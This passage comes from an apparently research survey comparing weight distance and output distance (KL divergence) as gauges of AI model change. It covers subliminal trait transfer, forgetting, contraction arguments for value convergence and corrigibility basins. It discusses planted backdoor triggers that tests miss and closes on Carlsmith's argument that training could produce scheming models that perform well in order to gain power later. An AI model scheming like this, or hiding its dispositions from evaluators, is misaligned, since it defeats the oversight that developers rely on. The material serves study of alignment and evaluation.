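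Getting from weights to a trait takes one more assumption. Suppose the teacher's update was itself one small gradient step on a loss $L_T$ that rewards the trait, so that $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes this loss by about

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \le 0$$

The student therefore improves by the teacher's measure, or at least doesn't get worse, without ever seeing that measure.

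Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights that start at (0, 0), and the trait is the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Training moves the teacher to (0.1, 0.1), where the trait is 0.2. The student copies only the output $w_1$, which is 0.1 in the teacher, and with $\eta = 1$ it moves to (0.1, 0). Its distance from the teacher falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and its trait rises from 0 to 0.1. If the student copied $w_1 - w_2$ instead, it would not move, because that output is 0 in both models.

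When a student and teacher start from different weights, training the student to copy one of the teacher's outputs does not reliably move the student's trait in the same direction as the teacher's. Suppose each model has one trainable weight $w$, which starts at 1, and two fixed weights, $c$ and $d$. The trait is $cw$ and the copied output is $dw$. If the teacher has $c = d = 1$, raising its $w$ to 1.1 raises both outputs. A student with $c = 1$ and $d = -1$ has to lower $w$ to bring its copied output closer to the teacher's, so its trait falls.

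### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. The student's Jacobian changes after the first step, so later steps are not guaranteed to point towards the teacher. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that the gradient for copying the spare outputs and the gradient for recognising digits agreed in sign on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. Removing this slight agreement at every step eliminated nearly all of the transfer, lowering the student's accuracy from 55% to 10%, the level of guessing, while the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before.

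Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to many steps in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. In the one-step case, the effect on the trait is the teacher's own learning signal multiplied by a matrix of the form $MM^\top$, which can't reverse the signal's direction. Over many steps this form no longer holds exactly, but they argue that part of it persists. They also note that the distance between student and teacher doesn't directly show how copying one output changes another.

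A large change in the teacher can weaken transfer. When Zhang and Chen increased the teacher's learning rate, the student did better at first because there was more to transfer. Once the teacher was beyond a certain distance from the shared starting point, the student did worse because the Jacobian at that point no longer described the teacher's outputs well.

Transfer also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the teacher's original weights and copied only its outputs for digits. Shared starting weights made transfer possible but didn't ensure it. A narrow ordinary network acquired the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate and a simulated quantum network at 95%, while convolutional networks (a standard type for images) barely acquired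 it.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the best-known language model experiments either. A teacher that gets its preference for owls from a system prompt has the same weights as the student at the start, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. Fine-tuning can only increase the student's distance from that teacher in weight space, even as the student's preferences become more like the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers, whose weights differ from the student's initial weights, and the theorem is more relevant to those.

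### Disputes about language models

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning in language models depends on the fine-tuning method. Transfer was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Training every weight seems to prevent subliminal learning in the language models tested, but not in general, since it occurred in the digit experiment, where the students trained all their weights.

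The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model was fine-tuned at rank 32 with its default system prompt. It then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present and in 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Both tests used the same weights, so the acquired preference was closer to a response to a familiar context than to a stable value.

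Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, agree that the effect requires low-rank training, but propose a common mechanism for it. They argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a single steering vector added to its internal signals, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its data almost eliminated the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in the trained student removed more than half of the trait. They attribute the failure of transfer between different models to the same concept having a different vector in each model, with different side effects on the numbers.

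They also found that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients masked the signal. The theorem, by contrast, assumes plain gradient descent. It guarantees only that a student won't move away from its teacher, so the effect can be too small to notice. Scaling each weight's step separately can break even that guarantee.

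*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) disputes the steering-vector account. In its experiments, student models learned a steering vector if the teacher had been steered with one, but not if the teacher had received a system prompt. Training a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's data also failed. Blank and colleagues took their reference vector from the effect of the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests to describe an animal. This difference could explain why only Blank and colleagues found a match, but not why training a vector directly failed.

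Hadley and Gultepe think that accidental features of the weights carry the signal. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1. If transfer depended on a meaningful connection between owls and particular numbers, the noise should have weakened it. The groups also disagree about where the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's prompted Llama students chose the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as much data and tuned the training settings for each set-up, and such differences may explain the conflict.

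Attempts to prevent transfer have also had mixed results. Liminal training starts by penalising the student for departing from the original model's outputs, then gradually removes the penalty. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced the transfer of animal preferences, and that paraphrasing the teacher's data often failed to stop it. In the digit experiment, liminal training mostly delayed the transfer, and the students still reached 49% accuracy.

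A student may acquire a different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed. In 75% of 900 cases, some other option gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". A test for the teacher's own preference can therefore miss the largest change in the student. The gains were concentrated among related options, and broadly similar groupings appeared across five models. This pattern is hard to explain as a purely accidental signal, unless the accidents affect related concepts in similar ways.

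## Weight distance compared with distance between outputs

The main alternative to weight distance is output distance, which measures how differently two models respond to a chosen set of inputs. The student model that acquired its teacher's preference for owls moved away from the teacher in weight space, but comparing the two models' answers would reveal the shared preference, as long as one of the questions was about animals.

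### KL divergence on a chosen set of prompts

The usual measure is KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers $y$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a company asks two models whether to tell its customers about a fault in a product. Model A answers "tell them" with probability 0.9 and "wait" with probability 0.1. For model B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of B from A is

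$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

Swapping the models gives 0.311, so the divergence depends on their order. An output distance averages the divergence over a stated set of prompts. If A and B give identical probabilities on a second prompt, the average divergence over the two prompts is 0.113.

KL divergence limits how much two models' behaviour can differ on the tested prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any particular behaviour can differ by at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. In the example, the limit is 34 percentage points and the actual difference is 30. An average divergence of 0.02 over whole answers limits the average change to 10 points, which is far more useful than the worst-case bounds on weight changes. But an average of 0.02 over 1,000 prompts still allows a divergence of 20 on one of them, and the limit doesn't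 apply to prompts outside the set.

Output distance also exists for models with different architectures. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, computed the log-probability that each of 1,018 models assigned to each of 10,000 fixed pieces of text. If both models predict the texts well, twice the KL divergence between them is approximately the variance of the difference between their log-probabilities:

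$$2\,D_{\text{KL}}(A\,\|\,B) \approx \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\ln p_A(x) - \ln p_B(x)\big]$$

Measured by how models predict text, the closest model to DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model was a DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, at a distance of 0.19 bits per byte. The base model's chat version was farther away, at 0.36. Weight distance can't compare the first pair because the two models have different numbers of weights. But the texts included patents, emails and computer code, so a small distance means that two models predict such documents similarly, which is not the same as giving similar advice.

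### How a small weight update changes the outputs

For small updates, a formula links the two kinds of distance. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ for a model with weights $\theta$, let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(y)$ with respect to the weights, and let $H(y)$ be the matrix of second derivatives. Expanding the divergence after an update $\Delta$ gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx -E[g(y)]\cdot\Delta - \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top E[H(y)]\,\Delta$$

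where $E$ averages over the original model's answers and over the prompts. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum once shows that $E[g(y)] = 0$, so the first term vanishes. Differentiating it again shows that $-E[H(y)] = E[g(y)g(y)^\top]$. This last matrix is the Fisher information matrix $F$, and so

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta = \tfrac12\,E\big[(g(y)\cdot\Delta)^2\big]$$

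The divergence is therefore about half the update's squared length, measured with $F$ weighting each direction by how strongly it affects the outputs. Ordinary Euclidean distance weights all directions equally.

A model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, illustrates what this weighting can and can't do. The model answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-w_1w_2})$, which is 73% at weights (1, 1).

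| New weights | Euclidean distance from (1, 1) | Fisher estimate of the divergence | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.0039 | 0.0042 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.025 | 0 |
| (100, 0.01) | 99 | 944 | 0 |

The first two updates have the same length, but only the first noticeably changes the output, and the Fisher estimate reflects this. The second update points along a symmetry, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small proportion leaves their product unchanged to first order. Every answer's probability is also unchanged to first order, so $g(y)\cdot\Delta$ is zero for every answer and $F$ assigns the update zero distance.

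The last two rows are exact rescalings, which leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the estimate should be zero. It isn't, because the rescaled copies lie on a curve and the formula measures along a straight line. Fisher weighting also fails for copies whose units have been reordered, because reordering is a discrete change and has no small first step to which $F$ could assign zero length.

The estimate can also be much too low. At weights (0, 0), changing either weight alone has no effect on the product, so $F$ is zero in every direction. But moving to (3, 3) raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 99.99%.

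Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, found a similar problem in practice. They trained networks on several tasks in sequence, penalizing changes to the outputs for earlier tasks. Even the exact second-order formula could perform poorly as the penalty. Their own approximation, which keeps the products of weights from different layers, performed better.

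### Output change and forgetting

The best-known comparison of weight and output measures concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of an open Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Some copies learned from example answers and others through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. At the same performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning copies lost less of their earlier performance on six unrelated benchmarks.

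Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment to find out what determines forgetting. They first trained a three-layer network to classify clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Training on examples taught it one arbitrary way of choosing among the correct digits, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct choice.

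For each measure of change, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the new model from the original | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of the original from the new model | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
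| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change (its strongest amplification of any input) | 0.58 |
| L1 size of the weight change (the sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Euclidean distance between internal activations | 0.55 |

The two KL measures clearly beat the weight measures, but Euclidean distance between the output probabilities was no better than the Fisher-weighted weight change. KL divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities, so it rises sharply when the new model assigns almost no probability to an answer that was plausible under the original. The list of measures doesn't include plain Euclidean distance between weights.

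Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting from the KL divergence on digits, the new task, so they didn't need any pictures of clothing, the old task. The Fisher weighting did use inputs from the old task, which should have helped it. Its modest result may mean that training moved the network beyond the region where the local formula is accurate.

An intervention gave stronger evidence than the fitted curves did. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfectly accurate labelling of the digits was closest in KL divergence to the original network's answers. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

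Reinforcement learning tends towards such solutions because it starts from the model's own answers. Suppose a network sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.5, "6" with 0.1 and "7" with 0.4. Discarding the wrong answer, "7", and rescaling the others gives 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "6". This is the fully correct distribution closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.51. Always answering "6" would also be fully correct, but with a divergence of 2.30. Both figures, like the accompanying theorem, use the KL divergence with the new distribution as the first argument. The measure that best predicted forgetting has the original first, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the result.

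In the language model experiments, the KL curve explained less of the variation, with an R² of 0.71. Two other studies further weaken the case for the proposed law. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. They also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and smaller KL divergences. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains 27% of the variation, though this isn't directly comparable with the R² of a quadratic curve.

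In some individual results, a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. When a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned from a larger model's answers, training on the arithmetic game gave a divergence of 1,255 and lowered scores on other tasks by 24 points. Training on instruction following gave a divergence of 61 but lowered the scores by 26 points. Each divergence was measured on prompts for its own task, so the two numbers may not be comparable. But the same mismatch appeared within a single task. On general knowledge, training the same model on its own correct answers gave a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's answers (39 against 48), but more forgetting (35 points against 29).

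In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents, then measured the correlation between KL divergence on those documents and forgetting on two benchmarks.

| Model and documents | Correlation with forgetting of instruction following | Correlation with forgetting of mathematics |
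|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, biomedical texts | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, biomedical texts | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation rests on only six data points, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. These results don't refute the law, but they give no reason to rely on it for this kind of training.

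Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning also had mixed results. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the invented news lowered its mathematics score from 50% to 24% without the penalty and to 28% with it. For the version with 3 billion weights, the penalty prevented nearly all of the loss.

### Forgetting and changes in values

Forgetting is different from a change of values. A model can become worse at algebra and still make the same recommendations, or start making different ones while keeping all its benchmark scores. Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety datasets in their measure of forgetting, but they averaged these with tests of knowledge and mathematics to get the overall drop.

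Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged abilities that post-training had improved, such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was 0.83 or more for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. If a model's caution and honesty also come mostly from post-training, fine-tuning may damage them too, though the experiment didn't test this.

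The most relevant evidence about values comes from Soligo and colleagues' bad-advice models. The generally misaligned model had about twice the KL divergence from the original that the narrow model had, even though its weights were closer to the original's. This is some support for using output distance, but it doesn't establish that KL divergence predicts changes in values more generally.

KL divergence also does not indicate the direction of a change. If a model complies with half of a set of borderline requests, raising that rate to 60% gives the same divergence as lowering it to 40%. A developer would still have to read the answers to find out whether the model had become more or less cautious.

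### Similar weights and similar behaviour

In an older experiment, Benjamin and colleagues repeatedly saved the weights of an image classifier during training and measured how far the weights had moved and how much the outputs had changed. As the weights moved further from their starting point, the outputs also changed more, though at a rate that varied during training. Between successive passes through the data, however, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so a larger move in the weights tended to go with a smaller change in the outputs.

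They also trained three copies of a network from different random weights. The copies started far apart in weight space and moved farther apart during training. But their outputs were nearly the same at the start and followed almost the same path early in training before diverging later.

Schürholt's thesis *Hyper-Representations* (2024) compared finished networks in collections of image classifiers, from small networks to ResNet-18. The networks in each collection differed only in their random seed. For every pair, Schürholt calculated the similarity of the weights and the similarity of the internal activations on the same images. After matching, the size of the correlation between these two similarities ranged from 0.1 to 0.78, and it was lower for larger networks and harder tasks. Adding shuffled copies reduced the correlation to nearly zero.

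Matching therefore makes weight distance more informative, but a correlation of 0.1 has little practical use. The result also bears only indirectly on values, because similar internal activations don't guarantee similar choices, and these networks only classified pictures.

### What output distance misses

The output distance between two networks depends on which prompts are used. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate the average output distance to within a few percent. But even an accurate average hides dispositions that appear on only a few prompts, as an average loss does.

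Output distance can also be larger for a change in style than for a harmful change in behavior. Making an assistant begin 30% of its answers with "Certainly" instead of 10% gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 on every prompt. Making it help with fraud on one prompt in 100,000 gives an average divergence less than a thousandth as large, even if the divergence on that prompt is 10.

Testing the right prompt may not be enough. Suppose a model's chance of giving a dangerous answer to some question rises from 0.001% to 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.01 with the original model first, as in the forgetting studies, and 0.06 with the new model first. The first version is good for detecting answers that a model has stopped giving, but someone worried about new misbehaviour should also calculate the second.

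The Fisher-weighted distance can also miss differences on inputs that weren't chosen, because $F$ averages over the chosen ones. In the earlier model that scores plans, moving the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) reversed some recommendations without changing any training score, so the distance for this move is zero when $F$ is computed on the training data. Plain Euclidean distance would at least show that the weights had changed.

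### Whether weights could reveal what tests miss

Two models with a weight distance of exactly zero must have the same dispositions, even on untested inputs, whereas matching outputs on a finite set of prompts cannot guarantee this.

A distance above zero is much harder to interpret than a distance of zero. Suppose a contractor returns a model that answers every test prompt as before, but whose weight vector has moved by 1% of its length. The distance alone doesn't show whether the contractor trained it on harmless text or planted a trigger for bad behaviour.

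Information in the weights other than distance might help predict a network's behavior. Schürholt trained simple statistical models to predict a network's accuracy from summary statistics of each layer's weights, without running the network on any images. The predictions explained at least 96% of the variation in accuracy in all four collections of networks, even after random shuffling of the units. But when Schürholt added a large amount of noise to the weights, the predictions became worse than guessing the average accuracy.

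Accuracy is also easy to measure by testing, and the predictor had many networks of known accuracy to learn from. To recognize a hidden disposition, a predictor would need to learn from models already known to have it. Researchers can make such models for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger switches on, and Schürholt notes that another group has extended this kind of weight analysis to detect them. A training set for a disposition that nobody has yet recognized seems harder to build.

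## Arguments that rely on nearness in weight space

Some arguments about alignment rely on nearness in weight space to predict where a process will end, not just to compare two finished models. The process may be the training of a single model or a series of models in which each trains the next.

### The contraction argument

Suppose each generation of AI models trains the next, for instance by writing its training data. One argument that the models' values will settle down goes like this:

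1. Every generation is a point in one space, and distance in that space measures how much two models' values differ.
2. The same process turns each model into its successor.
3. If two models each train a successor, the difference between the successors' values is at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the difference between the original two.
4. The values therefore converge over the generations.
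5. The values they converge to are good.

Step 4 follows from the first three by a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922. Let $X$ be a complete metric space, which means that whenever the points of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence has a limit inside the space. Let $T$ be a map from $X$ to itself, and suppose some number $q < 1$ satisfies

$$d(T(x), T(y)) \le q\,d(x, y)$$

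for all $x$ and $y$. Then $T$ has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, a point that $T$ leaves where it is. If $x_n$ is the result of applying $T$ to any starting point $x_0$ $n$ times, then

$$d(x_n, x^*) \le q^n\,d(x_0, x^*)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example $T(x) = \tfrac12x + 1$, which halves the distance between any two points and has the fixed point 2. Applying $T$ repeatedly gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 when starting from 10, and −2, 0, 1, 1.5 when starting from −6. The gap between the two sequences falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

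The factor has to be fixed because shrinking distances alone don't guarantee that a sequence settles. The map $x + 1/x$, applied to numbers from 1 upwards, brings any two points closer together, but no single $q$ below one works for every pair. Sequences that start at 1 and 3 reach about 2.9 and 3.9 after three steps, so the gap shrinks from 2 to about 1, but both sequences keep growing without limit. In the same way, two chains of models could become more alike in every generation while both drift indefinitely.

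### Weight distance and the premises

Weight space is complete under Euclidean distance, so it meets that condition. The requirement that $T$ map the space to itself is harder to meet, because a successor with a different architecture lies in another space. One could still compare the distance between two old models with the distance between their successors, but the ratio would partly reflect model size. If every weight differs by 0.01, two models with four times as many weights are twice as far apart. The distance between a model and its own successor would also be undefined, and there would be no common space to contain a fixed point.

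An obvious way out is to compare behaviour. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, model a chain in which each student learns from its teacher's outputs and then teaches a smaller student. Let $R$ be the share of ordinary requests that a model answers and $S$ the share of hazardous requests that it refuses. Its ability to tell the two apart is

$$h = \ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S}$$

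This is zero for a model that answers half of each kind and 4.4 for one with $R = S = 0.9$. If students have no overall leaning towards answering or refusing before they learn from the teacher, the equation for how $h$ changes with the generation number $l$ simplifies to

$$\frac{dh}{dl} = -a\,h + 4\gamma\tanh\frac{h}{4}$$

Here $a$ is the loss from making each student smaller, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the student follows its teacher. If $\gamma$ is half of $a$, every chain ends at $h = 0$, where models treat ordinary and hazardous requests alike. If $\gamma$ is twice $a$, a chain approaches one of two stable end points, depending on its first teacher. At one, models answer 98% of ordinary requests and refuse 98% of hazardous ones. At the other, they do the reverse.

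With a strong initial leaning, the model can have five fixed points, and the ability to recognise hazards persists only if the first teacher's ability exceeds a threshold. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, so the process in these cases isn't a contraction over the whole range, although every chain still converges. The model is very simple, with two kinds of request and two kinds of response. Du and colleagues found the relation between $R$ and $S$ consistent with published refusal data, but their predictions about many generations are untested.

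If a chain does stay within one weight space and its weights converge, its output probabilities converge too, but the output probabilities can also converge when the weights don't. Suppose each generation of the four-weight network (1, 2, 3, 4) swaps its two units. The weights alternate between (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 3), while the network computes the same function. Rescaling symmetry even allows the weights to move away without limit while the function stays the same. Convergence of weights is therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence of values, and evidence that the weights keep moving doesn't refute step 4.

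Convergence in the limit may also be too slow to be useful. The earlier calculation from emergent misalignment implies that guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point would require a relative distance below 0.011%. A model that starts 5% away from the fixed point would need 9 generations to get that close if each generation halved the distance, and 59 if each removed a tenth of the remaining distance.

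The second premise, that the process stays the same, is doubtful for systems that help design their own training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised improvement process may favour different changes or accept them more easily, so guarantees for the old process need to be checked again. Even if each version of the process is a contraction, alternating between versions can prevent convergence. For example, alternating between $\tfrac12x + 1$ and $\tfrac12x - 1$ leads to a permanent cycle between ⅔ and −⅔.

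*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides some evidence about repeated self-modification. In 54 experiments, six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrote their own system prompts, tested the results, and decided when to stop. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. One GPT-4o run, which Stroganov extended by hand, reached 101 versions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained common themes in all six models' prompts, though their wording kept changing.

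Stated values can thus stay stable even though the text that states them keeps changing. Weight distance would also miss any change in behavior that the new prompts caused in this experiment, because the models' weights never changed and the distance between successive versions was zero. However, Stroganov measured only the content of the prompts, not whether the models followed them.

### Whether the fixed point is good

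Banach's theorem does not support step 5. Suppose the intended value in the example $\tfrac12x + 1$ is 0, and the first generation has exactly that value. The second generation is then at 1, the third is at 1.5, and later ones approach 2. Repeating a contraction erases the influence of the starting point, whether or not it was correct. A perfectly aligned first model therefore gives no lasting protection unless the training process also leaves good values unchanged.

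Paul Christiano's argument for corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is an attempt to supply this missing premise. According to the account in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would probably pass the distortion on to its successors. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences, because it knows the overseer would want the errors fixed. A neighbourhood of starting preferences, called a basin of attraction, would then lead to the same result. This neighbourhood is a region of preferences and need not be a region of weight space.

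The post objects that the overseer's preferences may be distorted too, for example by an ideology or a dislike of opposing arguments. Converging to them is safe only if human values have their own basin of attraction. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that an AI designed to learn human values will converge to them if it starts close enough. In the comments on the first post, one reader guessed that the basin is thin in some dimensions and thick in others. Another expected several stable outcomes, because the AI would influence the people who correct it. This debate has no agreed measure of "close enough", and a small weight distance can't serve as one, since a small weight update can change preferences broadly.

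### How contraction depends on coordinates

Whether a process counts as a contraction also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a model is a pair of numbers and training multiplies the pair by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training halves each number but also adds twice the second number to the first. Suppose two models differ only in the second number. Their difference is 1 in the original units, or 10 if we measure the second number in units ten times smaller.

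| Generations | Difference, original units | Distance | Difference, smaller second unit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 10) | 10.00 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | (2, 5) | 5.39 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | (2, 2.5) | 3.20 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 | (1.5, 1.25) | 1.95 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.031) | 0.63 | (0.625, 0.313) | 0.70 |
| 10 | (0.039, 0.001) | 0.04 | (0.039, 0.010) | 0.04 |

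In the original units, one generation can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 2.12, so the map isn't a contraction. In the new units, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which multiplies every distance by at most 0.61. The models and the training are the same in both cases, and repeated application brings the models together either way.

For a matrix, convergence depends on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is 0.5 here. *A Spectral Approach to Fixed Points in Product Spaces* (2026) notes that a matrix's powers shrink to zero exactly when its spectral radius is below one, even if applying the matrix once stretches some distances enormously. *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm* cites a proof that some norm always exists in which the worst-case factor is as close as desired to the spectral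 radius. *Economic Networks* (2022) proves that if a matrix has no negative entries and a spectral radius below one, applying it enough times is a contraction even in the Euclidean norm. In this example, five applications are needed, and they reduce every distance to at most 63% of its original size.

The dependence on coordinates doesn't undermine the argument's conclusion. Two chains of models may still converge even if the distance between them doubles after one generation. If a process contracts distances in any one norm on a weight space, its sequences converge to the same point in every other norm. But the dependence weakens any assurance about the early generations, because errors can double before they shrink, and developers deploy models long before generation ten. The factor $q$ also depends on more than the models themselves, because rescaling a network's units can change which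 weights contribute most to the distance.

A wider choice of distances would make the argument empty. For example, repeatedly doubling numbers makes any error grow without limit under the ordinary distance. But suppose the distance from 0 to $x$ is $1/|x|$, and the distance between two different nonzero numbers is $1/|x| + 1/|y|$. This is a complete metric, and doubling both numbers halves the distance between them. By Banach's theorem, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... therefore converges to 0 in this metric. Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959 that such a metric exists for any map that has exactly one fixed point, provided that applying the map repeatedly creates no others. The argument therefore has to show that training contracts a distance that tracks differences in values, and the evidence against weight distance concerns whether it meets that requirement.

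### A better version for short fine-tuning runs

The contraction argument works best for short fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, because the models then have the same architecture and corresponding units, and over short distances their updates roughly add up. The one-step theorem about subliminal learning also guarantees that a student doesn't move away from its teacher. But a contraction must shrink distances by a fixed factor below one, which the theorem doesn't guarantee and ordinary training often doesn't do.

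Training removes only differences that affect the loss, so it can leave a difference in values in place. The earlier two-weight model, for example, scores plans by how good they are for the user when its weights are (1, 0), and by how much the user will approve of them when its weights are (0, 1). Both settings have zero training loss, so further training doesn't change them, and they stay 1.41 apart.

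A penalty on the distance from a trusted checkpoint $c$ would change this. Suppose we minimise

$$\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + 0.05\,\|w - c\|^2$$

by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step now shrinks the difference between the two models by 5%, and the process is a contraction with $q = 0.95$. If $c$ is (1, 0), both models converge to (1, 0) and score plans by whether they are good for the user. If $c$ is (0, 1), both end up scoring plans by whether the user will approve.

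In this version, the penalty makes the values converge, and the checkpoint determines which values they converge to. The checkpoint must also stay the same across generations. If each generation stays close to its immediate predecessor instead, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both remain fixed, so the difference never shrinks. Small steps alone don't correct errors in values.

The remaining difficulty for real models is that a short distance from the checkpoint still allows large changes in behaviour. A penalty on output changes, like the one Soligo and colleagues used, might work better, and output distance can also be measured for successors with new architectures. Applying Banach's theorem would require replacing KL divergence with a proper metric, such as total variation. Even then, a convergence result would cover only the prompts that the developers chose.

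### The nearest max-reward goal

The other argument concerns a single model during training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained with standard methods. Nearness is only one of many considerations behind this estimate.

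Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a chapter of that report, sets out the "nearest max-reward goal" argument. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to improve performance. A max-reward goal is one that earns roughly the highest reward the model's abilities allow on the training data. The argument runs:

1. When a model first understands that it is in training, it probably has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward.
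2. By then it knows enough to pursue high reward as a means to something else.
3. The easiest way for SGD to get maximum reward from it is to make it a schemer.
4. So SGD makes it a schemer.

For example, a model might want gold coins within the current episode, the period over which training rewards it. SGD could make it want gold coins for all time. The model would then have a reason to perform well now, so that it survives training and can collect more coins later.

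Carlsmith finds step 3 the least secure. The argument for it is that a huge variety of long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may well be near any starting point. Similarly, if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones around someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. The probability is 91% if all 110 are in independent random places. But Carlsmith adds that the analogy weakens if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. If they share a single address, the probability falls to 1 in 11, or 9%. Schemer-like goals may be clustered like this, since a model with a short-term goal has to start caring about the longer term to reach any of them.

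Carlsmith has three further doubts:

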